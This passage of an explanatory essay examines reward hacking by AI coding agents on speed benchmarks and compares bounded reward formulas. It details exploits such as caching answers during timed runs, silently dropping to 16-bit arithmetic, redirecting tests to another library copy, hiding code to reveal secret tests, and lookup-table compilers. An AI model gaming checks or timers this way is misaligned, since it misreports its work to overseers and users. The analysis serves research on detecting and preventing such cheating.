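The most common exploit is a variant of the ten-step example. The program computes with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which halves the memory each number takes and the data the program moves, and lets it use faster arithmetic units. It then converts the result back to 32 bits, and the lost digits stay within the tolerance. The caching exploit differs slightly from CUDA-L1's. The program did the full computation while the harness was checking its answer, then copied the stored answer during the timed runs, when outputs weren't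 checked.

On this sorting, 326 of the 589 flagged submissions (55%) exploited the correctness check and 234 (40%) exploited the timing. The rest used rarer methods of both kinds, such as moving work to background threads or skipping the mathematics after the first successful check. None of the four common exploits would raise a pass/fail score on a task the agent could already solve, because they save time or hide it, and a pass/fail reward doesn't depend on time.

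The proportions depend on the developers' rule for lower precision. They allow it when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some tasks don't need all 32 bits. A more permissive rule would shrink the largest category. The count also includes only the exploits that reviewers caught. The agents searched for fast kernels but weren't trained on the score, so the figures don't show how common each exploit would become if a reward reinforced it.

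The benchmark's defenses cover the correctness check as well as the timing. The developers set each tolerance by running the reference repeatedly on random inputs and adding a 25% margin. Their harness rejects all-zero outputs when the correct output isn't zero, and tests most tasks at about 16 different input sizes. It also shifts the data to a new memory address before every timed run, so a program can't use the address to look up an old answer.

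### Caches in ordinary Python libraries

The incentive also exists outside GPU programming. SWE-fficiency-Lite is a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent has to speed up widely used Python libraries such as pandas and SciPy. Each task comes with a script that runs a sample workload in a loop and reports the average time. The library's existing tests check correctness. Deng, Liu and colleagues gave an agent based on GPT-5.1 its measured speedup after every submission and asked it to keep improving (*PerfAgent*, July 2026).

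The agent matched or beat a human expert's speedup on 62 of the 100 tasks. A detector flagged 18 of those solutions as exploits, leaving 44, and the researchers reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Fourteen of the 18 stored results so that later passes through the loop had little or nothing to do. In one pandas task, for example, the script kept rendering the same six objects, so the agent added a cache to the rendering function, which doesn't help someone who renders each object once. If the first of 100 runs takes one second and the other 99 take almost no time, the average falls to about a hundredth of a second and the speedup is close to 100x.

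Unlike CUDA-L1's caches, these usually return correct answers, so a stricter output check wouldn't reject them. Nothing checks the assumption that every timed run does the full job.

Repeating the workload is a standard way to reduce timing noise, but here it had also made exploits possible. Deng and colleagues changed the script to time only the first run, which added less than 3% variation on average. When they ran the same agent again, flagged solutions fell from 18 to 3. These were single runs, but the drop is large and the explanation fits the exploits they had found. The change didn't solve the problem for every model. Their full system also times only the first run, but when it used the open model Kimi-K2, screening for exploits still cut its score from 46 tasks to 32.

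Another flagged solution skipped work only in cases the tests didn't cover. The task was to speed up the printing of large arrays in xarray, a library for labelled data. The agent added a shortcut that formatted only the first and last rows of very large arrays. The arrays in the timed script were large enough to trigger the shortcut, but those in the library's tests weren't, so all the tests passed. In a matplotlib task, the agent postponed a rotation until a later operation needed the result. The timed script had no such operation, so the rotation never ran.

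### When specialization is good engineering

Engineers routinely tune programs to known workloads, and it would be odd to call that cheating. Compilers can do it automatically through profile-guided optimization, which records how a program behaves on typical inputs and rearranges the code to suit them. Machine-learning kernels are an even clearer case, because developers tune them for the exact sizes they will encounter and often recompile them when the sizes change, as Vedadi Gargary and colleagues note. KernelBench states the input sizes in the task, so a kernel that works only at those sizes meets the task's requirements.

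*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, July 2026) discusses which speedups should count as legitimate. The benchmark gives agents 12 slow C programs to speed up and checks the results with hidden tests. Several agents produced speedups that ordinary optimization could hardly explain. The audited cases included raw scores of 107.9x, 110x and 492.8x, whereas no verified result exceeded 23.5x. In one case, the agent studied how the test program used the code and rewrote the code to fit that use, without changing the tests.

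The researchers concede that this resembles profile-guided optimization, but they do not accept treating the benchmark's inputs, validation procedure or expected answers as part of the solution. Their practical test is whether the same method would still help on an equivalent workload. After they tightened the task descriptions and reran the audited cases, the valid results ranged from 1.0x to 13.1x.

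One of their added rules shows the difference. It requires a dictionary's lookup function to return values that the program stored, and forbids calculating them from the keys. If a benchmark stores the value 2n under every key n, a dictionary that stores nothing and doubles the key will pass every test and run very fast, but it is useless with any other set of values. Arranging the stored entries so that the processor can fetch them faster would speed up lookups with the benchmark's values and with others.

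Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the replacement test doesn't settle every case. If a company will only ever run one workload, code that fits only that workload may be exactly what it needs. A single expert judged the suspicious results, and another might have judged some of them differently. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) raises the same difficulty. It describes kernels that passed KernelBench's check with false speedups of 50x to 120x. Some returned fixed outputs for particular inputs, which is plainly an exploit. Others dropped redundant operations, which is good engineering if those operations can't change the result for any input the task allows.

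The task description therefore has to state which inputs count, and the check has to cover them. If a matrix-multiplication kernel is supposed to work for matrices of any size, *Kernel Contracts* recommends testing it at randomly chosen sizes that weren't in the benchmark. A specialized program can also test whether its input has the expected form, then run the fast method if it does and the original method if it doesn't. This test adds some time to every call, so a speed reward would encourage the agent to leave it out unless the correctness check includes inputs that need the original method.

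### If correctness were proved

A mathematical proof of equivalence would cover every input, which no finite set of tests can do. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, tried this with Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs that a computer checks. The agent received a slow function f and had to write a faster function f′, together with a proof that the two return the same result for every valid input. In symbols, the task is to

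minimize the running time of f′, subject to a proof that f = f′

With this condition, an agent that leaves out two of the ten steps gets no reward if those steps affect the result, because no valid proof exists. Ye and colleagues check each proof in a fresh copy of the code, so the agent can't make its task easier by editing f. The agent produced faster versions, with valid proofs, for 156 of 189 small functions. The three largest speedups, up to 128,292x, came from replacing long sums with formulas that give the same total directly.

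A model that can see the timed inputs might store their answers and return wrong results for everything else. Requiring a proof of correctness prevents this, so seeing the inputs can affect only which cases run fast. The model could still tailor its code to those inputs somewhat, so Ye and colleagues withheld them in their experiments.

Timing is still a problem. The median speedup across the 189 functions was 1.117x, about the same as the average false speedup of 1.12x that Shypula and colleagues had measured between identical programs. Ye and colleagues cite that false speedup as their reason for timing each pair of functions nine times in alternating order, on a fixed processor. A proof that two functions return the same result also does not rule out caches that return correct answers. The functions in the Lean experiments had no side effects, which left little room for such caches, but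 Python libraries leave plenty.

GPU kernels are harder to prove correct because their arithmetic involves rounding. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues deal with this by proving that the kernel and its reference would agree if both calculated with exact real numbers. Agents first rewrite both in a simpler form the proof software can handle, and tests confirm that the rewritten versions' outputs match the originals' bit for bit. The method proved this agreement for 11 of the 14 kernels that went through the whole process, and its first stage had already caught the two empty ones.

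The proof leaves out rounding and treats a number at any precision as an approximation of a real number, so a kernel that secretly computes in 16 bits could satisfy the same specification as one that uses 32. Catching the most common exploit in Nvidia's count would therefore still require a numerical check. Leaving out rounding also meant that one kernel failed even though it may be accurate enough in practice. It approximated an exponential with a shortened series, which isn't equal to the exponential, so no proof was possible.

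The proofs also take too much time and compute to run on every kernel in training. The median kernel took 143 minutes and 5.7 million agent input tokens. At that rate, checking the 20,480 kernels from Kevin's final run would take about 49,000 hours of processing. A team could more easily run proofs only on the few kernels it intends to use, but training would still depend on the faster check.

Even if every output could be proved correct perfectly and effortlessly, programs could still exploit the timer, as with CUDA-L1's extra streams. Timing is difficult even without such attacks. When Chambon and colleagues added running time to a correctness reward, noise and unstable training left the programs barely faster and sometimes less often correct. Improving the timing and changing the reward and GRPO raised one model's rate of correct solutions in the fastest half from 30.7% to 50.4%, with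 no loss of overall correctness.

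## Whether speed tasks are gamed more often than test-scored tasks

If speed rewards are easier to exploit than test-based ones, models should cheat more often on speed tasks. Early figures suggest that they do. In June 2025, METR published counts of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3 on two benchmarks, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST is a collection of software tasks, many of them scored pass/fail, with a maximum score of 1. RE-Bench consists of research-engineering tasks, some of which ask the agent to make a program run faster.

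METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's HCAST runs and at more than 43 times that rate on RE-Bench. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the RE-Bench rate as 30.4%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run. The task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model while keeping the final weights close to the original script's. The obvious exploit is to skip the training and submit a copy of the reference weights.

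METR offers explanations for the gap that are unrelated to speed. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. Some of the RE-Bench exploits also came from tasks that don't reward speed. In one group of these, the agent builds a system that solves programming-contest problems, and the score is the system's accuracy. Some of what METR counted as cheating there was o3 trying to read answers that didn't exist, and METR acknowledges that calling this cheating is debatable.

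The lack of a ceiling on speed scores can't easily explain the task with the 100% cheating rate. The score on that task is the logarithm of the running time in seconds, so running 1,000 times as fast improves it by only about 7 points. o3 also wasn't being trained on the score, and METR takes the cheating as evidence of what o3 had learned in earlier training. Rates from evaluations therefore measure how readily a trained model looks for exploits on a given kind of task, not how strongly a speed reward would reinforce an exploit once the model had found it.

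### A replication with ten runs

METR also tried asking o3 not to cheat on the fine-tuning task. It ran each version of the prompt 20 times and counted how often the model's first response contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces the results. The rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat", 70% with "Please do not reward hack", and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer had probably intended. With 20 runs per prompt, these differences could be due to chance.

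A software engineer later ran o3 ten times on the same task, in a slightly different version of the benchmark, and a language model judging the transcripts marked all ten runs as cheating. Neither telling o3 that it couldn't just copy the reference model nor giving it much longer and clearer instructions made a difference. A warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the count to three in ten. If the warning had no effect, a difference that large would occur only about three times in a thousand. When the engineer rewrote the task as a casual request from a colleague, without the warning, o3 went back to cheating.

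This was a week-long project with a lightly tested judge, but one sentence in the prompt changed the rate by 70 percentage points while the task and its scoring stayed the same. In the METR comparison, HCAST and RE-Bench differ in far more than one sentence, so the difference in their rates may not come from how they are scored.

### Exploits in ordinary code optimization

GSO (General Software Optimization) is a benchmark in which agents try to speed up real software projects. A solution succeeds if it passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. To detect gaming, the benchmark's developers built a system in which GPT-5 judges each solution several times and the majority verdict is used. GPT-5 also sees the tests, the expert's solution and a description of what counts as gaming. The developers checked hundreds of the flagged solutions by hand while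 tuning the detector.

On average, the detector classified about 30% of a model's solutions as exploits. Many of these failed the correctness tests, but exploits that passed them made up 18% of all attempts. In one case, o3 made the tests load a different, already installed copy of the library, so the benchmark never timed the code it was supposed to.

Other cases are closer to careless engineering. One task involved selecting rows from a dataset by number. If the numbers form an unbroken sequence, the library can take the rows as a block, which is about 100 times faster than collecting them one by one. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 checked for an unbroken sequence using only the first, middle and last numbers. The list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 passes this check, so the program returns row 3 where the user asked for row 7. The correctness tests missed the mistake because random lists rarely have this pattern.

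On GSO, the exploit rate fell as the developers raised the required speedup. At the standard threshold of 95% of the expert's speedup, exploits made up only 1–5% of attempts. Most exploits were therefore slower than good legitimate solutions, unlike the false speedups of 18x and 374x in kernel benchmarks. GSO times each solution on a varied set of workloads, which probably helps, since a shortcut that works for one kind of input doesn't speed up the others.

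Even if only 1–5% of attempts are exploits, they can make up a large share of the successes. If a model reaches the threshold on 20% of tasks and 3% of its attempts are successful exploits, then 15% of its apparent successes are false. Removing the exploits moved o3 from second place to sixth on GSO's leaderboard.

But GSO contains only speed tasks, so its rates don't show whether the same models would have cheated less on tasks that only required passing tests. The same is true of *SOL-ExecBench*, whose automated screening flagged 14.5% of submissions.

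### KernelBench against ALE-Bench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks using the same models and search method. The researchers took 43 kernel tasks from KernelBench and 10 problems from ALE-Bench, where the aim is to write a good heuristic for a job such as scheduling or packing. In each run, an agent edited its program for 100 steps and could see only a public score. The researchers then calculated a private score meant to reflect real use, and counted a run as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one.

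By this definition, 73.8% of the KernelBench runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs were hacked. This difference may not mean that speed tasks are more fragile, because the two private scores measure different things. The ALE-Bench private score comes from a larger set of test cases for the same problem, while the KernelBench private score is the speed of training a complete model with the new kernel installed. A legitimate kernel can easily be faster by itself without speeding up that training.

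Suppose a kernel takes up so little of the training time that improving it has no measurable effect. The private speedup will then be close to 1x, and timing noise will put it below 1x about half the time. Zhao and colleagues would count each of those runs as a hack, though the agent did what the public task asked. They would also count a kernel that runs fast but fails when used to train a model. The 73.8% figure therefore combines kernels that are exploits with honest work that doesn't transfer.

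ALE-Bench also awards higher scores for better solutions, so a program can keep improving after it produces valid answers. The comparison is therefore between timed performance and another graded score, not a pass/fail reward.

The results also depend on how the agent works. In some versions of the experiment, the model had to review its own history for signs of exploitation, either at random steps or whenever the public score improved.

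| Agent | KernelBench hacking rate | ALE-Bench hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro, no review | 81.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex, no review | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no review | 84.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the three, no review | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| Average, review at 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Average, review after each improvement | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Without reviews, all three models had a higher rate on KernelBench. With a review after each improvement, the order reversed, although the tasks and scores hadn't changed. Zhao and colleagues also measured the size of the false gains, meaning how far the public improvement exceeded the private one, relative to the starting program. Without reviews, the average excess was larger on ALE-Bench for all three models. With only ten ALE-Bench problems, those averages are very uncertain (2.2 plus or minus 2.1 for Gemini-3-Pro),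 but they don't support the idea that kernel tasks produce larger false gains.

One result does fit the earlier analysis of search. On KernelBench, the share of tasks with a public improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Further selection for measured speed mostly added gains that disappeared in real use, whether they came from exploits or from legitimate kernels that didn't transfer.

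### High rates on test-scored tasks

The main part of *SpecBench* covers only tasks scored by tests. Zhao and colleagues gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task came with a written specification and visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but hidden-test scores were often much lower.

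The most blatant exploit came from an agent that was supposed to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher.

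So an exploit can outscore honest work even when the score stops at 100%, if the honest work is incomplete. Here the exploit scored less than twice as high as the honest work, and a finished compiler would have closed the gap. On a speed task, the gap can remain even after the honest work is finished, because an exploit can score far above the fastest honest program.

Deliberate exploits like the table were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination. In a database task, one program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers count such failures as reward hacking, so their measure is broad in much the same way as their KernelBench measure. Even a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision, without access to *SpecBench*, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the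 hidden ones, mainly because it failed to reject invalid programs.

Narrower definitions also produce high rates on test-scored tasks. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max to fix bugs in SWE-bench Pro. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful fixes as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. Rogero also cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, in which agents must recreate complex programs without seeing the source code. Both rates are well above o3's average on RE-Bench, and neither benchmark rewards speed.

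METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate on METR's general software suite than any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffolding. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. METR uses this suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete half the time. Each exploit could add no more to the score than an honest success, but together they made the measurement almost useless. The estimated horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

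*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Researchers built eight varied settings for specification gaming, some without programming, and found that every frontier model they tried used exploits. *ImpossibleBench* gives models programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by departing from the instructions. Rogero notes that more capable models generally cheated more on it, except for Claude models. *EvilGenie*, by contrast, found hard-coding in only about 1–2% of runs on well-posed problems.

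Task difficulty seems to explain some of this variation. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found cheating in 16% of successful runs on its hardest tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents routinely use deception or exceed their permissions on hard tasks, either to finish the work or to appear to have finished it. Rogero also cites a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks could start cheating on harder versions.

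Difficulty confounds METR's original comparison if RE-Bench tasks merely happen to be harder than HCAST tasks. But scoring speed can itself make an easy task hard, so some of the effect of difficulty may be an effect of scoring speed. An agent that passes all the tests can't gain anything more from a pass/fail score. If the same agent has to make its program faster, it will eventually run out of honest improvements while a better score is still available.

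### Kernel exploits that save no time

Even in kernel training, models often cheat in ways that have little to do with timing. AutoTriton's developers trained it to write kernels using a reward for correctness alone. *DR. KERNEL* reports that about 10% of AutoTriton's kernels for KernelBench's single-operation tasks were hacked, and a speed reward can't have caused those exploits.

The early, smaller version of Kevin also cheated by copying the PyTorch reference, which gained no speed. In February 2026, researchers who fine-tuned GPT-5 to write kernels described six types of exploit, none of which gained speed either.

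These cases make raw counts from kernel training hard to interpret. If a model trained on measured speed produces exploits in 15% of its kernels, and a model trained on correctness alone would have done so in 10%, the speed reward accounts for only 5 percentage points. The 10% figure for AutoTriton can't serve as the baseline for other projects, because they use different models and checks, but it shows that the baseline can be well above zero.

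The type of exploit matters as well as the number. A pass/fail reward would have rewarded copying the reference, as Kevin's reward did, but it would have given no additional reward for CUDA-L1's extra streams. Only exploits that save or hide time are evidence that a speed reward is more fragile. A study's single total for all exploits in kernel code therefore overstates how many the speed reward caused.

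### What a capped score hides

Exploits are also easier to notice on speed tasks. A 374x kernel speedup is suspicious before anyone reads the code, whereas a program that passes tests by printing stored answers gets the same score of 1 as one that solves the problem.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 speed runs and 100 of 1,000 pass/fail runs contain exploits, and 60 of the speed exploits have implausibly high scores. A researcher who inspects only outliers will find those 60 but miss the other 40 speed exploits, whose scores look ordinary, and all 100 pass/fail exploits. The reported rates will be 6% for speed runs and 0% for pass/fail runs, although the true rate is 10% for both.

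METR had to search its two benchmarks differently for this reason. On RE-Bench, staff looked for unusually high scores and inspected those runs by hand. They found exploits in three groups of tasks, then read every o3 run in those groups and found many more cases, because a lot of the attempts to cheat had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. High scores didn't help identify cheating on HCAST, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read o3's outputs and flag suspicious runs for human review.

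METR then compared the two search methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two exploits. The model-based monitor also found two that the search for high scores missed, and that search found one that the monitor missed. The monitor therefore caught two of the three exploits found through high scores. If it caught two thirds of exploits in general, the true rate on HCAST would be about 1%, compared with the reported 0.7%.

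The monitor would have had to miss about 98% of the exploits on HCAST for uneven detection to explain the whole gap between HCAST and RE-Bench. Five exploits by a different model are too few for a precise correction, but they suggest that uneven detection accounts for only a small part of METR's result. Visible scoring code and task difficulty are more serious problems for the comparison.

Researchers can detect exploits without relying on the score. *EvilGenie* (Gabor and colleagues) compared hidden tests, a check for edited test files and a language-model judge. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added little. *GSO*'s detector also judges the code, but its rates can't be compared directly with *EvilGenie*'s because the two judges didn't use the same definition of cheating.

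*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants known exploits in 89 command-line tasks, such as a hidden solution or a readable copy of the tests. The benchmark records whether the agent opens them, so every recorded case is genuine. Agents can also cheat in ways nobody planted, so the measured rates are lower bounds. But a researcher could plant the same exploits in speed tasks and pass/fail tasks and count their use the same way in both.

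### The same model on both kinds of task

Comparisons between studies also have to account for differences between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested models on 25 scenarios that offered a chance to cheat. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. That is nearly an 80-fold difference on the same scenarios, larger than the 43-fold difference between METR's two benchmarks.

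The cheating rate also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time in Gray Swan's scenarios and about 30% of the time on another benchmark, which *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes as still in progress.

Zhong and colleagues recently reported results for one model on both speed tasks and other tasks. When told to cheat, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of attempts on KernelBench, in an evaluation centered on a single task, and in 39% of attempts across 77 Terminal Bench tasks. This suggests that the unprotected KernelBench harness was easier to fool, but it doesn't show that a model would try to fool it without being told to.

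peralice found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most of the environments on the unfinished benchmark, averaging about 10% overall because of two exceptions. On a separate task, which was to speed up a Python library, the model did cheat. It moved an unusual amount of work outside the timed function and tailored its code to the inputs used for scoring. The contrast fits the idea that speed tasks are more tempting. But peralice chose this task because it had known flaws and raised the target score to make it harder, and describes the whole investigation as tentative.

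Fable 5.2 may also have recognized that the other environments were tests of its honesty. In one environment where it did cheat, adding a line saying that the benchmark measured agent behavior cut its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. An ordinary optimization task has fewer signs that anyone is checking for cheating, so part of the difference may come from how easily the model can tell what each task is testing.

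### An experiment that changes only the reward

None of these studies varies only the reward. To do that, a team could train two copies of a model on the same kernel tasks, with the same prompt asking for correct, fast code. The harness would check and time every kernel from both copies. One copy would receive a reward of 1 for each kernel that passed, and the other would receive the measured speedup as its reward. Reviewers would then inspect random samples from both copies without knowing the scores or which reward had produced each kernel.

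The types of exploit would be as informative as the totals. If timing is the cause, hidden work and skipped steps should become common under the speed reward and stay near their starting rate under the pass/fail reward. Copies of the reference should be about equally common under both rewards, at least while the model still struggles to write correct kernels. If every type of exploit increased equally under both rewards, the weakness would be in the tasks or the correctness check.

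A version of the experiment that needs less compute would skip the training and only tell an existing model how its work will be scored. That would show whether expecting a speed score makes the model look for exploits. It would not test how a false 18x speedup affects later training updates, where the lack of a ceiling on the speed reward should matter most.

The training version would need several runs for each reward. A single run can supply thousands of kernels, but they aren't independent, because an exploit the model discovers early can spread through the rest of the run. Suppose a team does three runs with each reward, and exploits take over all three speed runs and none of the pass/fail runs. If the reward made no difference and exploits were going to take over three of the six runs anyway, a split that clean in either direction would still occur one time in ten. With five runs for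 each reward, the chance of an equally clean split is less than one in a hundred.

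## What bounding the speed reward fixes and what it costs

The speedup ratio has no practical ceiling, but several kernel-training projects now bound the reward they compute from it. Their methods range from a simple cap to a few fixed reward levels. All of them limit how far an exploit can outscore a legitimate kernel, but they also discard some information about how fast the legitimate kernels are.

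### The formulas in use

Liu and colleagues use a cap. In *DR. KERNEL*, the basic reward is

score = 1 + min(speedup, 3), if the kernel is correct

score = 0, if it is not

A correct kernel that is no faster than PyTorch scores 2, and no kernel can score more than 4. The researchers added the cap to keep rare timing errors from producing huge rewards, and they noted that current models seldom achieve genuine speedups above 3x. This matches their own results on KernelBench's tasks with short sequences of operations, where only 2.1% of the kernels from their 14-billion-parameter model were correct and at least twice as fast as PyTorch.

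For CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues limit the speedup after converting it to standard deviations from the mean:

smoothed reward = clip((speedup − mean) ÷ standard deviation, −1.5, 1.5)

The clip function replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. The value 1.5 was chosen because a 1.5x speedup was considered a significant achievement, but the formula sets the upper limit at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. The speedup at which the reward stops rising therefore depends on the other scores. If the mean and standard deviation come from fifteen legitimate kernels spread between 0.9x and 1.5x, the reward stops rising at about 1.48x. Adding an 18x exploit to the group raises both the mean and the standard deviation, which moves that point to about 8.4x. GRPO then normalizes the rewards again, which gives the exploit an advantage of 3.85, almost the same as without clipping.

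A logarithm compresses large speedups before any limit applies. Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, trained models to translate C and PyTorch programs into CUDA, Nvidia's GPU programming language. Their reward for a correct program includes

speed term = clip(log₂(speedup), −0.5, 4)

The speed term adds 1 to the reward for each doubling of speed and is clipped at 16x. The reward also includes a penalty for running times that vary a lot between runs, and an unclipped score from a small neural network that ranks programs by features of their code, such as how they access memory. The experiments compare the reward with and without this network, but not with and without the clip.

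*AMDKernelVault* squares the logarithm. A kernel gets 0.4 for compiling and another 1 for being correct. If it is also faster than the reference, it gets

speed bonus = min(0.375 × (log₂ speedup)², 1.5)

The bonus reaches its maximum at a 4x speedup, for a total score of 2.9. Squaring makes the bonus tiny near 1x. A 2% speedup, which could easily be timing noise, adds 0.0003, but a real 10% speedup also adds only 0.007.

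*CUDA Agent* uses a milestone reward, which has a few fixed levels, each for reaching a stated speed target. Its harness compares each kernel with PyTorch's default mode, which runs operations one at a time, and with the usually faster code that PyTorch's compiler produces.

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | −1 |
| Correct | 1 |
| Correct, and takes over 5% less time than default PyTorch | 2 |
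| Correct, and takes over 5% less time than both baselines | 3 |

The 5% margin filters out small timing errors. If a kernel is exactly as fast as a baseline and the timing errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%, it will appear to clear the margin less than 1% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5%, it will do so 16% of the time, so milestones still need a reasonably steady timer.

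### An 18x exploit against an honest 1.5x kernel

The next table applies these formulas to an exploit with a false speedup of 18x and to two honest kernels. It omits CUDA-L1's smoothed reward, which depends on the rest of the group.

| Reward | Exploit, 18x | Honest, 1.5x | Honest, 1x | Honest speedup needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin's score, no limit | 18.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 18x |
| Capped ratio (Liu and colleagues) | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 3x |
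| Clipped logarithm (Mahmud and colleagues) | 4 | 0.58 | 0 | 16x |
| Capped squared logarithm (*AMDKernelVault*) | 2.9 | 1.53 | 1.4 | 4x |
| Milestones (*CUDA Agent*) | 3 | 3 | 1 | about 1.05x |
| Pass/fail | 1 | 1 | 1 | any |

(The row for the clipped logarithm covers only the speed term. The row for milestones assumes that the 1.5x kernel beats both baselines by more than 5%.)

Under Kevin's score, the exploit leads the 1.5x kernel by 16.5 points, and all four bounded rewards reduce that lead. With a KL penalty at β = 1, a 16.5-point lead multiplies the exploit's odds by about 15 million, while the capped ratio's lead of 1.5 multiplies them by 4.5. A low ceiling also removes the heavy tail that catastrophic Goodhart depends on and preserves more of the ranking among honest kernels. In the earlier group of sixteen, a 3x cap widens the gap between the best and worst honest advantages from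 0.15 to about 1.3, although the exploit's own advantage only falls from 3.87 to about 3.6.

The rewards use different scales, so comparing the size of the exploit's lead can be misleading. It is fairer to divide the exploit's lead over the 1.5x kernel by that kernel's lead over the 1x kernel. This gives 33 for Kevin's score, 3 for the capped ratio, 5.8 for the clipped logarithm and 10.7 for the squared logarithm. *AMDKernelVault*'s formula gives the exploit a slightly smaller lead than the plain cap does, but it rewards a 1.5x speedup so little that honest improvement counts for less relative to the exploit.

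Only the milestones make exploits and honest solutions score the same again, and only on tasks where an honest kernel can reach the top level. If the best honest kernel beats default PyTorch but not the compiler, it scores 2 and the exploit scores 3. This happens most while the model is still weak, and it was probably common at the start of *CUDA Agent*'s training. Before training, its base model beat the compiler on 27.2% of KernelBench tasks, and on only 2% of those with a complete model architecture. After training, it beat the compiler on 96.8% of all tasks.

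With milestones, smaller exploits are also enough to get the top reward. On a task where a kernel that does all the work can only match the speed of the compiler's code, one that skips 6% of the work would reach the top milestone, with a measured speedup too small to look suspicious.

### Raw speedup against milestones

*CUDA Agent* directly compares an unlimited speed reward with milestones. Its developers trained a second version of their model in which a correct kernel's reward was the compiler's time divided by the kernel's time, and an incorrect kernel's reward was −1. They tested both versions on all 250 KernelBench tasks and kept the fastest correct kernel that the agent wrote for each task.

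| Result | Trained on raw speedup | Trained on milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct kernel | 96.8% | 98.8% |
| Faster than default PyTorch | 90.4% | 98.4% |
| Faster than PyTorch's compiler | 60.4% | 96.8% |
| Geometric-mean speedup over the compiler | 1.25x | 2.11x |

(The geometric mean multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root, so one enormous speedup affects it much less than it would an ordinary average.)

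The milestone version's kernels were correct only slightly more often, but they were much faster. The developers attribute this to raw speedup being sensitive to outliers and favoring easy tasks. Suppose one task has such an inefficient reference that a kernel can easily go from 10x to 12x, while on another task it takes hard work to go from 0.97x to 1.07x. A raw speedup reward gives 2 more points for the first improvement and 0.1 for the second. The milestones give nothing for the first and at least 1 point for the second, which shifts training towards tasks where the model's kernels are still slower than the compiler's.

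This experiment measured the quality of the optimization, but the developers didn't count exploits under either reward, and they describe the same protections against cheating for the whole system. Besides adding a ceiling, milestones replace a continuous score with steps and add a second baseline. Testing a version with a capped ratio would have helped separate these effects. The benefit may also be smaller under GRPO, which already rescales the scores within each task. *CUDA Agent* used PPO, where a task with large speedups can have more influence on the update.

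*AMDKernelVault* reports that its training was not very sensitive to the exact value of the cap. It gives only a qualitative rating, but the claim is plausible. On one benchmark of Triton kernels, the trained model's correct kernels had an average speedup of 1.46x. A kernel with that speedup gets a bonus of only 0.11 out of a possible 1.5, so moving the cap would change few honest scores. The finding doesn't conflict with the previous experiment, which compared capped and uncapped rewards rather than different values of the cap.

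### Good kernels and excellent ones

A bounded reward gives the same score to all correct kernels above its limit. *AMDKernelVault* gives examples of legitimate kernels with speedups of 5.18x and 9.13x that both scored 2.9. CUDA-L1's 64x kernel for diagonal matrices would score no more than a 3x kernel under Liu and colleagues' cap, and under milestones it would score no more than a kernel that beats both baselines by 6%. Once a model reliably passes the limit, the reward gives it no incentive to look for a better algorithm.

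This may matter less in practice than it seems. *CUDA Agent*'s reward gives nothing for speed beyond the 5% margin, yet the agent's kernels averaged 2.11 times the compiler's speed, possibly because the techniques needed to beat the compiler at all, such as merging several operations into one kernel, often save far more than 5%. The evaluation also let the agent work for up to 200 turns and kept its fastest result.

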